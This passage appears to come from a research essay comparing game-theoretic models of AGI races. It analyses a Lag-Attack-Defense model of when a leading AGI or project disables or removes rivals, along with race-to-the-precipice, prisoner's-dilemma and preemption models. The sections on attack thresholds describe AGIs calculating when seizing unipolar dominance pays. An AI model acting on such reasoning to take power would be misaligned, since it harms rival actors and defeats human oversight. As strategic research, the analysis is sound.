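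For ordinary defenders, whose p is between .80 and .95, q matters little. An error of .3 in q would change the result by at most .06, so a modeller who is confident that the rival patches slowly doesn't need to know much about the lag.

The two priors can't be refined entirely separately, because attack time appears in both. The next table shows the effect of halving or doubling one average at a time, starting from the second case, where the leader's chance is .43.

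| Average changed | Halved | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Attack time (730 days) | .62 | .26 |
| Defense time (365 days) | .31 | .57 |
| Lag (120 days) | .38 | .50 |

Attack time has the largest effect. The lag has the smallest effect because it is short compared with the attack, so even a doubled lag rarely outlasts the attack. But in the third case, where the lag is longer than the attack, the lag matters more than the defense time. A 1 percent increase in defense time raises P by about p(1 − p)(1 − q) percentage points, and a 1 percent increase in the lag raises it by about q(1 − q)(1 − p). A 1 percent increase in attack time lowers P by the sum of these two amounts.

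Benchmarks and patching records provide little evidence about how long it takes to remove a rival permanently, which is the most useful thing to find out. Most of the available data concern p for disabling attacks, where extra precision helps least.

### When the durations depend on one another

A faster AI would presumably be faster at both attack and defense. If both speed up equally, the offense-favouring condition is just as likely as before, because it compares the speed of attack with the speed of defense. The lag-favouring condition becomes more likely if the lag doesn't shrink as well. This is why p stays at .33 from the second case to the third while q rises from .14 to .62.

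If the lag also became ten times shorter, at 12 days, the leader's chance would fall back to .43. With a lag of 40 days, the chance would be .57. The leader's chance therefore depends on how much the lag shrinks when progress speeds up.

In his 2019 post on gradual takeoff, Kokotajlo thought the leading project could keep a lead of four months to three years while progress became 10 to 100 times as fast. He later withdrew this claim in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. For example, a leader that has 100 ideas its rival lacks is one year ahead if the rival finds 100 ideas a year. If the rival speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 ideas put the leader only about five weeks ahead.

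Whether the lead in time shrinks depends on where new ideas come from. Kokotajlo compares projects that keep all their ideas secret to two identical cars that accelerate onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time does not change. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. The third case therefore fits a race between secretive projects that do most of their own research. If most progress is public, the lag should shrink too, and the leader's chance should be closer to its value in the second case.

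The formula assumes that attack and defense times vary independently around their averages. In the second case, defense takes half as long as attack on average, but p is still one third because a slow defense will sometimes meet a quick attack. Suppose instead that both durations depend entirely on how fast AI turns out to be, so that defense always takes exactly half as long as attack. Then the offense-favouring condition never holds. The leader wins only if the lag is more than half the attack time, which has a probability of

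120 / (120 + 365) = .25.

So the assumption of independence accounts for .18 of the original .43. The effect is smaller in the third case, where the chance rises from .75 to .77. If defense always took somewhat longer than attack, the leader would always win.

The lag and the defense time may be related as well, since a poorly funded laggard would tend to be both late and slow. At the extreme, if the two always rose and fell in proportion, the leader's chance in the second case would drop from .43 to .40, because long lags would coincide with long defense times in races that the leader would often have won with just one of them.

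A modeller can also introduce dependence by averaging the priors too early. Suppose someone doesn't know whether a capable AI could remove a rival as easily as it could disable one, and gives the first and second cases equal weight. The leader's chance is then halfway between .99 and .43, or .71. If the modeller first averages the priors, p is .60, q is .54 and the formula gives .82. That is too high, because p and q are both high in one case and both low in the other. It is safer to run the model separately for each case and average the results.

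### Why narrow distributions give false certainty

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein used normal distributions instead of exponential ones. In the first of their two examples, the lag (LT) averages 60, the attack (AT) 6 and the defense (DT) 3, with standard deviations of 3, 1 and 1. The leader wins if LT + DT − AT is positive. This sum has an average of 60 + 3 − 6 = 57 and a standard deviation of √(3² + 1² + 1²), or about 3.3. The average is about 17 standard deviations above zero, so the leader is practically certain to win.

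In the second example, the averages are 15, 30 and 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. The combined average is now 15 + 3 − 30 = −12, and the combined standard deviation is the square root of 19, or about 4.4. To win, the leader needs a result at least 2.75 standard deviations above average, which has a probability of .003.

That figure is correct given the inputs, but nobody could know the inputs so precisely. The example assumes about 95 percent confidence that the attack takes between 24 and 36 units of time. The leader's chance would be .5 if the true average were 18 instead of 30, and .92 if it were 12. A person who thought averages of 30 and 12 equally plausible should therefore put the chance at about .46, not .003. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a similar effect in a different model, where the race becomes deterministic as uncertainty about what superintelligence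 requires disappears.

Widening the normal distributions doesn't work well. With standard deviations three times as large, the leader's chance in the second example rises to 18 percent, but the defense has a 16 percent chance of taking negative time.

A log-normal distribution avoids this problem. It is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so durations can't be negative, and a duration is as likely to be half the median as twice the median. The table uses a narrow version, with 80 percent of the probability between half and twice the median, and a wide version, with 80 percent between a fifth of the median and five times the median. In the three worked cases, each normal distribution has a standard deviation equal to 10 percent of its average.

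| Averages for attack, defense, lag | Normal | Narrow log-normal | Wide log-normal | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 60 (first example) | about 1 | about 1 | .93 | .94 |
| 30, 3, 15 (second example) | .003 | .25 | .43 | .39 |
| 7, 43, 120 (case 1) | about 1 | about 1 | .98 | .99 |
| 730, 365, 120 (case 2) | .001 | .30 | .46 | .43 |
| 73, 36.5, 120 (case 3) | about 1 | .88 | .74 | .75 |

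The wide log-normal and exponential results differ by at most .04 because the two distributions, despite their different shapes, are about equally spread out. The upper end of the 80 percent range is about 22 times the lower end for an exponential duration and 25 times for the wide log-normal. So the spread matters much more than the choice of distribution, and the exponential formula is a reasonable shortcut for someone who is unsure about each duration by a factor of five.

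The shortcut is less reliable if the attack has several sequential steps. Suppose a removal attack still takes 730 days on average but consists of four equal exponential steps. Very quick attacks are then rare, and the leader's chance in the second case falls from .43 to .28. Pimpale's scheme has to go through research, factories and launches, so the lower figure is more realistic for that kind of attack.

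### Ranking the inputs

The modeller's definition of an attack has the largest effect. For two rival states, changing the definition from disabling the rival to removing it lowers the leader's chance from .97 to .47. The table shows how much each of the other inputs changes these two figures when it varies over a plausible range.

| Input | Disabling attack (.97) | Removal attack (.47) |
|---|---|---|
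| Ratio of lag to attack time | .78 to over .99 | .36 to .76 |
| Ratio of defense to attack time | .95 to .98 | .29 to .68 |
| Shape of the distributions | .95 to .97 | .34 to .50 |

The first row treats the earlier spans for attack times as 80 percent ranges and combines them with the 80 percent range for the lag. The ratio of lag to attack time could then be about 13 times higher or lower than its middle value for disabling attacks, and about 7 times higher or lower for removal attacks. The second row varies p from .40 to .75 for disabling attacks and from .10 to .60 for removal attacks, though the removal range is a guess. The third row compares the exponential formula with the wide log-normal and with a four-step attack.

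For disabling attacks, the ratio of lag to attack time is clearly the most important of the three inputs. For removal attacks, the first two inputs matter almost equally, and a slightly wider guess for p would reverse their order. The shape of the distributions matters least, but only among distributions that reflect real uncertainty. Normal distributions with standard deviations of 10 percent, for example, would lower the removal estimate to .02, a bigger change than any in the table.

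### How published probabilities compare

Forecasts of a single dominant power should be compared with the removal estimates, because a disabled rival can recover. The forecasts should also be lower than the model's results, since the model assumes that the leader attacks whenever it can.

The question *Will transformative AI result in a singleton?* (2023), on the forecasting site Metaculus, asks whether very powerful AI will lead to one dominant actor or a multipolar world. The site showed a 50 percent chance of a singleton, with a range from 17 to 74, when 54 people had made forecasts, and 33 percent when 59 had. Because the forecast moved so much with so few participants, it is weak evidence for any particular number.

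The post *outcomes of the geopolitical singularity* gives one person's estimates. The leading project has a two-thirds chance of trying for a unipolar outcome, and three quarters of those attempts end in existential catastrophe. The final probabilities are about 17 percent for a unipolar outcome, 25 percent for a multipolar one and 58 percent for catastrophe. But the catastrophes include AI takeovers, some of which would be unipolar in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's sense. By their definition, the post's probability of a unipolar outcome could be anywhere from 17 to 75 percent.

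If the leader attacks with a probability of two thirds, the probability for two rival states falls from 47 percent to 31 percent. This is close to the 33 percent on Metaculus but well below the 50 percent, so the match means little.

Other published figures describe easier or different achievements:

- In his 2019 post, Kokotajlo gave at least a 30 percent chance that one project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual takeoff, whether or not it used that ability. His later correction removed one of the main supports for this estimate.
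- A thinly traded prediction market, *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*, stood at 64 percent. It asks only whether the first superintelligence will become more powerful than any single government before a second one exists, which doesn't require removing anyone.
- *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that the first state to break an AI agreement might win the resulting race with a probability close to .5 if others notice quickly, and with a much higher one if it builds a lead first. The .5 means that either state could win, whereas in the Lag-Attack-Defense model a leader with no lead succeeds with probability p and the alternative is a multipolar outcome.
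- In a survey of 350 foreign-policy experts, Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, found that 46 percent expect only a few actors to be able to develop frontier AI in 2035. Even a few such actors would still make a multipolar world.

The most detailed simulation of how a lead might grow, in Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), concerns income rather than attacks. It models two economies, one of which starts with an advantage in AI that lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The gap then grows or shrinks depending on how much AI helps to build better AI, how much useful experience comes from using it, and how much of the extra income goes into hardware.

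In about half of the 4,000 runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The share ranged from 39 to 62 percent, depending on the head start's length and how quickly investment adjusted. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly affected convergence between the two economies, which occurred in 20 to 24 percent of runs in every case. The feedback determined whether a gap grew, and the head start mainly affected its size.

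These shares depend heavily on the ranges from which the inputs are drawn, so they are not probabilities of dominance, and Sytsma doesn't present them as forecasts. AI progress was self-reinforcing in 96 percent of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. The number that controls this was equally likely to take any value from −0.30 to 0.50, so the range alone made it positive, meaning self-reinforcing, in about 62 percent of all draws. A range from −0.50 to 0.30 would have made it positive in only 37.5 percent.

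The timing is more useful for a race model. Even with self-reinforcing AI progress, the runs that reached a 100-fold gap took about ten years on average. A leader that had to become 100 times richer than its rival before it could remove it would therefore have an attack time near the top of the earlier range. With a seven-month lag and an average attack time of ten years, q is only .06.

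## What changes when the racers choose their actions?

In the calculations so far, the leader attacks whenever it can. A real leader would also consider what it would lose if the attack failed, and a laggard might attack or offer a deal instead of only defending itself. The two priors then affect what the actors do as well as whether an attack works.

### When an attack is worth the risk

In a later part of their draft, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give each actor its own beliefs about the three durations and a value for each outcome. The leader compares attacking, which may succeed or fail, with leaving the laggard alone. If its chance of victory is P, attacking is better when

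P × (value of winning) + (1 − P) × (value of failing) > value of not attacking,

which is the same as

P > (value of not attacking − value of failing) / (value of winning − value of failing).

Suppose winning is worth 100 to the leader, living alongside its rival 50 and a failed attack 0. The leader then attacks if P is above .5. The earlier estimate for one state removing another was .47, based on a prior of .33 for the offense-favouring condition and an average lag of seven months. At that estimate, the leader doesn't attack and the outcome is multipolar. But if the prior were .37, or the average lag were nine months, P would be just above .5, so the leader would attack and the chance of a unipolar outcome would rise from zero to about one half. In the basic model, either change would raise that chance by only .03.

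The jump is sharp because the example fixes the threshold exactly. A modeller who thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between .3 and .7 would put the chance of a unipolar outcome at .20 if P is .47 and .25 if P is .50. That is still a bigger change than in the basic model, because a higher P makes the attack more likely to happen as well as more likely to succeed.

The prior hardly affects the decision when the chance of winning is far from the threshold. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect an AGI to value winning much more than not attacking, and failing only somewhat less. If winning is worth 100, not attacking 10 and failing 0, the leader attacks whenever its chance of winning is above .1, which is true under almost any plausible prior. They conclude that leaders will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty, such as lost trade or retaliation.

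Nuclear retaliation would be such a penalty. If a failed attack is worth −900 in the first example, the threshold rises to 950/1,000, or .95. The leader would then still hold back even if a modeller doubled the estimate of .47 to .94.

The P in the threshold is the leader's own belief. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the first AGIs will have roughly our beliefs about the durations if they have roughly our evidence, but quite different beliefs if they know far more or far less. A modeller may therefore need separate priors for what the leader believes and what is true. In the first example, an overconfident leader that puts its chance of success at .7 will attack even if the true chance is .47.

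The laggard's choice is easier. Suppose it would lose 100 units if disempowered and 1 unit by building a defense, and the defense has a 53 percent chance of being ready in time. Even if the laggard sees only a 10 percent chance of an attack, defending prevents an average loss of 5.3 units, which is more than the 1 unit it gives up. So the basic model's assumption that the laggard always defends itself is reasonable.

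### Uncertainty about who is ahead

If the laggard can attack too, the lag counts against it. Its attack is ready at LT + TT + AT and the leader's defense at TT + DT, so the attack succeeds only if

AT + LT < DT.

The laggard can therefore succeed only if defense takes longer than attack by more than the lag. If the leader only defends itself, the laggard's chance is about .22 with the same exponential averages that gave the leader a .47 chance.

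An actor that doesn't know whether it is ahead has to average its chances of success as leader and as laggard, which gives about .35 if it thinks the two positions are equally likely. With an attack threshold of .4, an actor that knows it leads would attack, while an unsure one would not. The .35 is an overestimate if the other side might attack, because a laggard could lose before its own attack is ready. That danger also makes a defense more valuable. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest that making AGIs less certain of their position would make a multipolar outcome more likely.

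They acknowledge that this may surprise political scientists, who often find that better information about relative strength prevents wars. But it does so by helping rivals agree on a deal, and this version of the model has no deals.

### Several rivals

A unipolar outcome requires the leader to defeat every rival. If the leader had a .92 chance of defeating each of five rivals and the results were independent, its chance of defeating all five would be .92^5, or .66. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that attacking several rivals divides the leader's resources, which lengthens each attack.

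The results would not be independent, however, because the same leader carries out all the attacks. If it is quick against one rival, it is probably quick against the others. Without knowing how the results are related, we can say only that the chance of beating all five is between .60 (if no two rivals ever survive together) and .92 (if they all survive or fall together).

The lag also links the results against different rivals. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's illustration, .91 of the .92 comes from cases where the lag is longer than the attack. If that is the closest rival's lag, the other rivals are even further behind, so a leader that can attack all five at once, as quickly as it could attack one, beats them all with a probability of at least .91. Multiplying the five chances together therefore gives far too low a figure in this example.

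The independence assumption matters even more when the chance against each rival is moderate. If the leader has an independent .47 chance of beating each of five rivals, it beats all five with a probability of about .02. If instead attacks are equally likely to be easy, with a .9 chance against each rival, or hard, with a .04 chance, the average chance against each rival is still .47. But the leader now beats all five with a probability of about .30, almost entirely from the easy case.

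Having many rivals also makes defending more attractive, because each actor has more opponents that might attack it and a smaller chance of beating them all. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still don't recommend simply having more AGI projects, because that would make it harder for humanity to decide against building AGI, or to detect and disable dangerous systems.

### Why the racers might not make a deal

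The costs of war leave room for a deal that both sides would prefer. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the leader would win a war with probability .7, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 60 to the leader and 20 to the laggard. Any division that gives the leader between 60 and 80 is better for both than war.

If such deals hold, the outcome is multipolar whatever the priors are, and the priors determine only the terms. A leader with a .47 chance of winning would accept 37, while one with a .97 chance would demand at least 87.

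Fearon's two obstacles, private information and distrust, could still prevent a deal. Suppose first that the leader knows its chance of winning is .8, so war is worth 70 to it. The laggard thinks the chance is .5 and will concede no more than 60. The leader can't convince the laggard by announcing its strength, because a weaker leader would say the same thing. It could prove its strength by revealing how the attack works, but then the laggard might learn how to block it.

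Trust is a problem even when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose they settle on 65 for the leader, and a year later its chance of winning a war has risen from .7 to .9. War is now worth 80 to the leader, more than the 65 it gets from the deal, so it has a reason to break the deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leader's chance of winning to stay constant or rise over time if capability grows at least linearly. Concessions would make the problem worse by strengthening the leader.

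It would help if AGIs were built to tell the truth and keep their agreements, because they could then trust each other. Large gains from trade would also help, because the leader would lose them by attacking. If trade raised the value of not attacking from 50 to 70 in the first example, the threshold for attacking would rise from .5 to .7.

### When the danger is a careless winner

In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, a long lead is dangerous for the laggard because it gives the leader time to attack. In many other race models, the danger is that developers in a hurry will build an AI that nobody can control. A long lead can make everyone safer in those models, because the leader can slow down and still stay ahead.

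*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known model in which the racers choose their actions. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first, and its AI is safe with probability s. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Here e measures enmity, so at e = 1 a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

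Suppose that there are two teams and both know that the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth s − Δ to the laggard, while losing is worth (1 − e)s, so it prefers to overtake if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses exactly Δ/e, or full safety if the gap is larger than e, and the risk of disaster is

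1 − Δ/e.

With e = 1, the risk is .8 when the gap is .2 and .3 when the gap is .7. Greater enmity makes the laggard more willing to gamble, so the leader has to take more risk to stay ahead.

Extra competitors raise the risk of disaster here, whereas in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model they protect against domination. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and each capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. With e = 1, each of n teams chooses a safety level of 1/n, so the risk of disaster is .5 with two teams and .8 with five.

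Knowing the gap in capability increases the average risk. For two teams with those capabilities, the average gap is one third, so the average risk is two thirds if everyone can see the gap, compared with one half if nobody can. Seeing the gap reduces risk only when it is larger than .5, which happens a quarter of the time. Rivals can relax if they discover they are far apart, but they cut corners if they discover they are close. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager study this trade-off in a model where the better performer is likely, but not certain, to win.

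*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, adds time. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh describe it as a model of a dynamic race to deploy a risky technology, in which waiting lets the actors learn more. A simple calculation, not taken from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, shows why the length of the lead matters. If every six months of research halves the risk, and the leader waits until just before its rival could deploy, a two-month lead leaves 79 percent of the original risk, a seven-month lead leaves 45 percent and a two-year lead leaves 6 percent.

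That calculation assumes the laggard doesn't respond to a long lead by skipping its own research. If the laggard does, the leader has less time than it thinks.

### Races between two countries

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to build AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the other still finishes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c to reflect the added danger.

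Accelerating when the other country is cautious raises a country's chance of being first from .5 to 1 − x. Both countries therefore accelerate, whatever the other does, if

(.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is .3, so the left side is 16. If c is 10, each country accelerates even though both would be better off if neither did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 20, mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do.

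This model has no lag because the countries are identical. The offense-favouring condition would matter by increasing A − B, because coming second is worth less if the winner can remove the loser. A prior that raises this difference makes acceleration more attractive.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race in which AGI may arrive in any round and AI brings some income before then. With c at 10 and a 10 percent chance that AGI arrives in a given round, countries committed to fixed strategies can remain cautious if caution earns at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. This is a demanding requirement, because caution would have to be the more profitable policy before AGI arrives.

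The moratorium model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* adds a capability gap between the countries. Each country can pause, which removes the risk of losing control of AI, or race, which leaves a 15 percent risk if it wins. If the AI stays under control, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The harm from uncontrolled AI is C, which can be greater than 1. The parameter σ measures uncertainty about what superintelligence requires.

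A country keeps a mutual pause only if C is at least

(W/.15) × (1 − e^(−.15/σ)) × (the other country's chance of winning) − 1,

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. The table applies this formula with W = 1 and σ = .1, values that the paper uses in one of its charts.

| Capability gap | Leader's chance of winning at equal safety | Cost at which the leader keeps a mutual pause | Cost at which the laggard does |
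|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .50 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| .1 | .73 | .4 | 2.8 |
| .2 | .88 | 0 | 3.6 |

A wider gap makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. The leader would probably win anyway and doesn't want to risk a disaster, while the laggard's best hope is that the leader slows down.

A capability gap can raise or lower the total risk. Suppose C is 2. If the countries are equally capable, two outcomes are stable: both pause and there is no risk, or both race and the risk is 15 percent. With a gap of 0.2, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which gives the laggard a 38 percent chance of winning and makes the total risk about 6 percent. That is lower than the risk when equally capable countries race, but higher than when they both pause.

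In this model, the prior favouring offense belongs on the winner's advantage, W. If a loser gets nothing when the winner removes it and otherwise does as well as the winner, W is the probability that the winner successfully attacks and removes the loser. Lowering W from 1 to .47 reduces the cost needed for a mutual pause between equally matched racers from 1.6 to .2. The paper bases the 15 percent risk on surveys of AI researchers and assumes the other values.

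### The follower's share and the "suicide region"

In these two models, the prospect of a severe enough catastrophe can lead both sides to hold back. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it cannot once the race is under way.

In Tan's model, whoever deploys AGI first pays an investment I. The AGI is safe with probability π, in which case its value V goes partly to the follower, who gets a share S, and otherwise to the leader. If it is unsafe, both lose D. An actor prefers to deploy first once

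V > I / [(1 − 2S)π].

D does not appear in this threshold, because an unsafe AGI costs the follower as much as the leader. But D does affect whether deploying is worthwhile at all. The leader expects to gain from it only if

V > [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π].

Suppose the investment is 10, the chance of safety is 80 percent and a catastrophe causes a loss of 500. If the follower gets nothing, an actor prefers to go first once AGI is worth 12.5, even though the actor expects a loss unless AGI is worth at least 137.5. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the suicide region, and a worse catastrophe widens it.

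Sharing the prize raises the lower threshold. If the follower gets a quarter of the prize, the threshold doubles to 25. The follower would have to get about 48 percent for the threshold to reach the level at which deployment benefits the two sides together.

The follower's share connects this model to the earlier estimates. Suppose that a leader with safe AGI removes its rival with probability P, and that the two otherwise divide the value equally. The follower's expected share is then (1 − P)/2, and the threshold for deploying first becomes

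V > I / (Pπ).

Both sides deploy sooner when a rival is easier to remove. The threshold is about 27 when P is .47 and about 13 when P is .97. This link between the models is not in Tan's paper.

The main reason to doubt Tan's result is that D cancels only if holding back doesn't make the deployment any safer. An actor that waits might give its rival the confidence to do more safety research, and D would then be a reason to wait. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins, whereas in an ongoing race each side takes its rival's acceleration for granted. Whether catastrophic risk deters the racers therefore depends on whether one side's restraint can change what the other does.

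Beliefs about safety also matter, because an actor that fears catastrophe can be the most eager to go first if it thinks its own AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's. If it puts the probability of safety at .80 for its own AGI and .75 for its rival's, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 500, going first reduces its expected loss by .05 × 500 = 25. That exceeds the investment of 10, so the actor would deploy even if AGI had no economic value.

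In Tan's account, a long lag makes the leader cautious again if the leader can verify the lag. A leader that knows its rival is years away can ignore the threat of coming second and wait until deployment is worthwhile. But good monitoring also lets a laggard see when the leader is about to finish, and the laggard may then deploy an unsafe system in desperation.

### Hidden progress

Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. While the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

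If the risk per unit of time is constant, the decision to race depends on how that risk compares with the growth gained by racing. When both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the risk is below this amount, racing is better for both and they won't pace themselves indefinitely. If a firm slows down while its rival races, its growth rate falls by (1 − g)α. If the risk is above this second amount, slowing down is better even when the rival races, so constant racing is not stable. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both stable.

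In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are .5 and 1. Raising β to 1.5 lowers the first cutoff to .25, because a higher β means that two firms that race together gain less, so they have less to lose by pacing. In the other models, by contrast, making it worse to come second encourages racing.

The lag in this model is the time between developing a capability internally and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the progress. A firm that secretly races can build a lead that its rival notices too late to undo by racing too. So the longer the lag, the more tempting it is to cheat.

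The lag's effect depends on how high the risk is. Below the first cutoff, the firms won't keep pacing at any lag, and above the second, they can do so at any lag. Between the cutoffs, they can keep pacing only if the lag is no longer than a certain maximum. In the example, which uses a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk, that maximum is about .20 units of time if the risk is .7, and .61 if it is .9. These units are abstract, so we can't use the figures to work out how many months of secrecy would be too many.

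Secrecy can help or hurt. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, actors that don't know their position in the race are less likely to attack. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress undermines mutual restraint. They suggest placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to make progress visible. A modeller therefore needs to know whether the main danger is a deliberate attack or a race in which nobody trusts the others to slow down.

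### When a lead grows by itself

Sytsma's simulation of two economies does not include attacks, so the offense-favouring condition does not affect it. Sytsma uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that reinforces itself through economic feedback, and distinguishes the capacity to dominate from the intention to do so.

The model follows gaps in the quality of AI, in how widely each economy uses it, and in hardware. Quality helps an economy use AI more widely, and wider use provides experience that improves quality. Suppose that the quality gap and the usage gap would each shrink by 20 percent a year if the other were zero, but that each also grows by 30 percent of the other's size. If the gaps start out equal, both then grow by 10 percent a year. A lead can therefore become permanent even if AI doesn't directly speed up AI research. (These percentages are invented for illustration.)

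If the two gaps affected each other by only 10 percent, the same head start would fade by 10 percent a year.

Sytsma also simulates the follower's attempts to catch up. Acting while the gap is small works much better than acting later, especially if the lead comes from investment and experience. If AI is rapidly improving itself, even a strong response usually has little effect once the gap is large. A follower that believes this has a reason to act early, before it knows whether the lead would have lasted.

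### How the priors enter each model

None of these models estimates the probability that defense takes longer than attack, or that a lag outlasts an attack. The last column of the table shows where their numbers come from.

| Model | Offense advantage | Lead or lag | Direction of the effect | Source of the values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, with choices | defense time compared with attack time | lag added to the laggard's defense time | both make attacks more likely and more successful | assumed examples |
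| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | none; enmity is the closest | visible gap in capability | a wider gap lowers the risk of disaster; enmity raises it | assumed |
| Abraham and colleagues | difference between coming first and second | none | a larger difference favours acceleration | symbols only |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | winner's advantage | gap in capability | a larger advantage favours racing; a wider gap makes the leader more cautious and the laggard less | 15 percent risk based on surveys, the rest assumed |
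| Tan | low share for the follower | time until the rival can deploy | a low share speeds up deployment; a long, verified lag slows it | assumed |
| Fudenberg and Koh | none; harm from a rival's progress is the closest | delay before a rival sees new progress | more harm makes pacing easier; a longer delay makes it harder at intermediate risk | assumed examples |
| Sytsma | none | length of the initial head start | a longer head start widens gaps that feedback makes grow | wide ranges, based partly on evidence |
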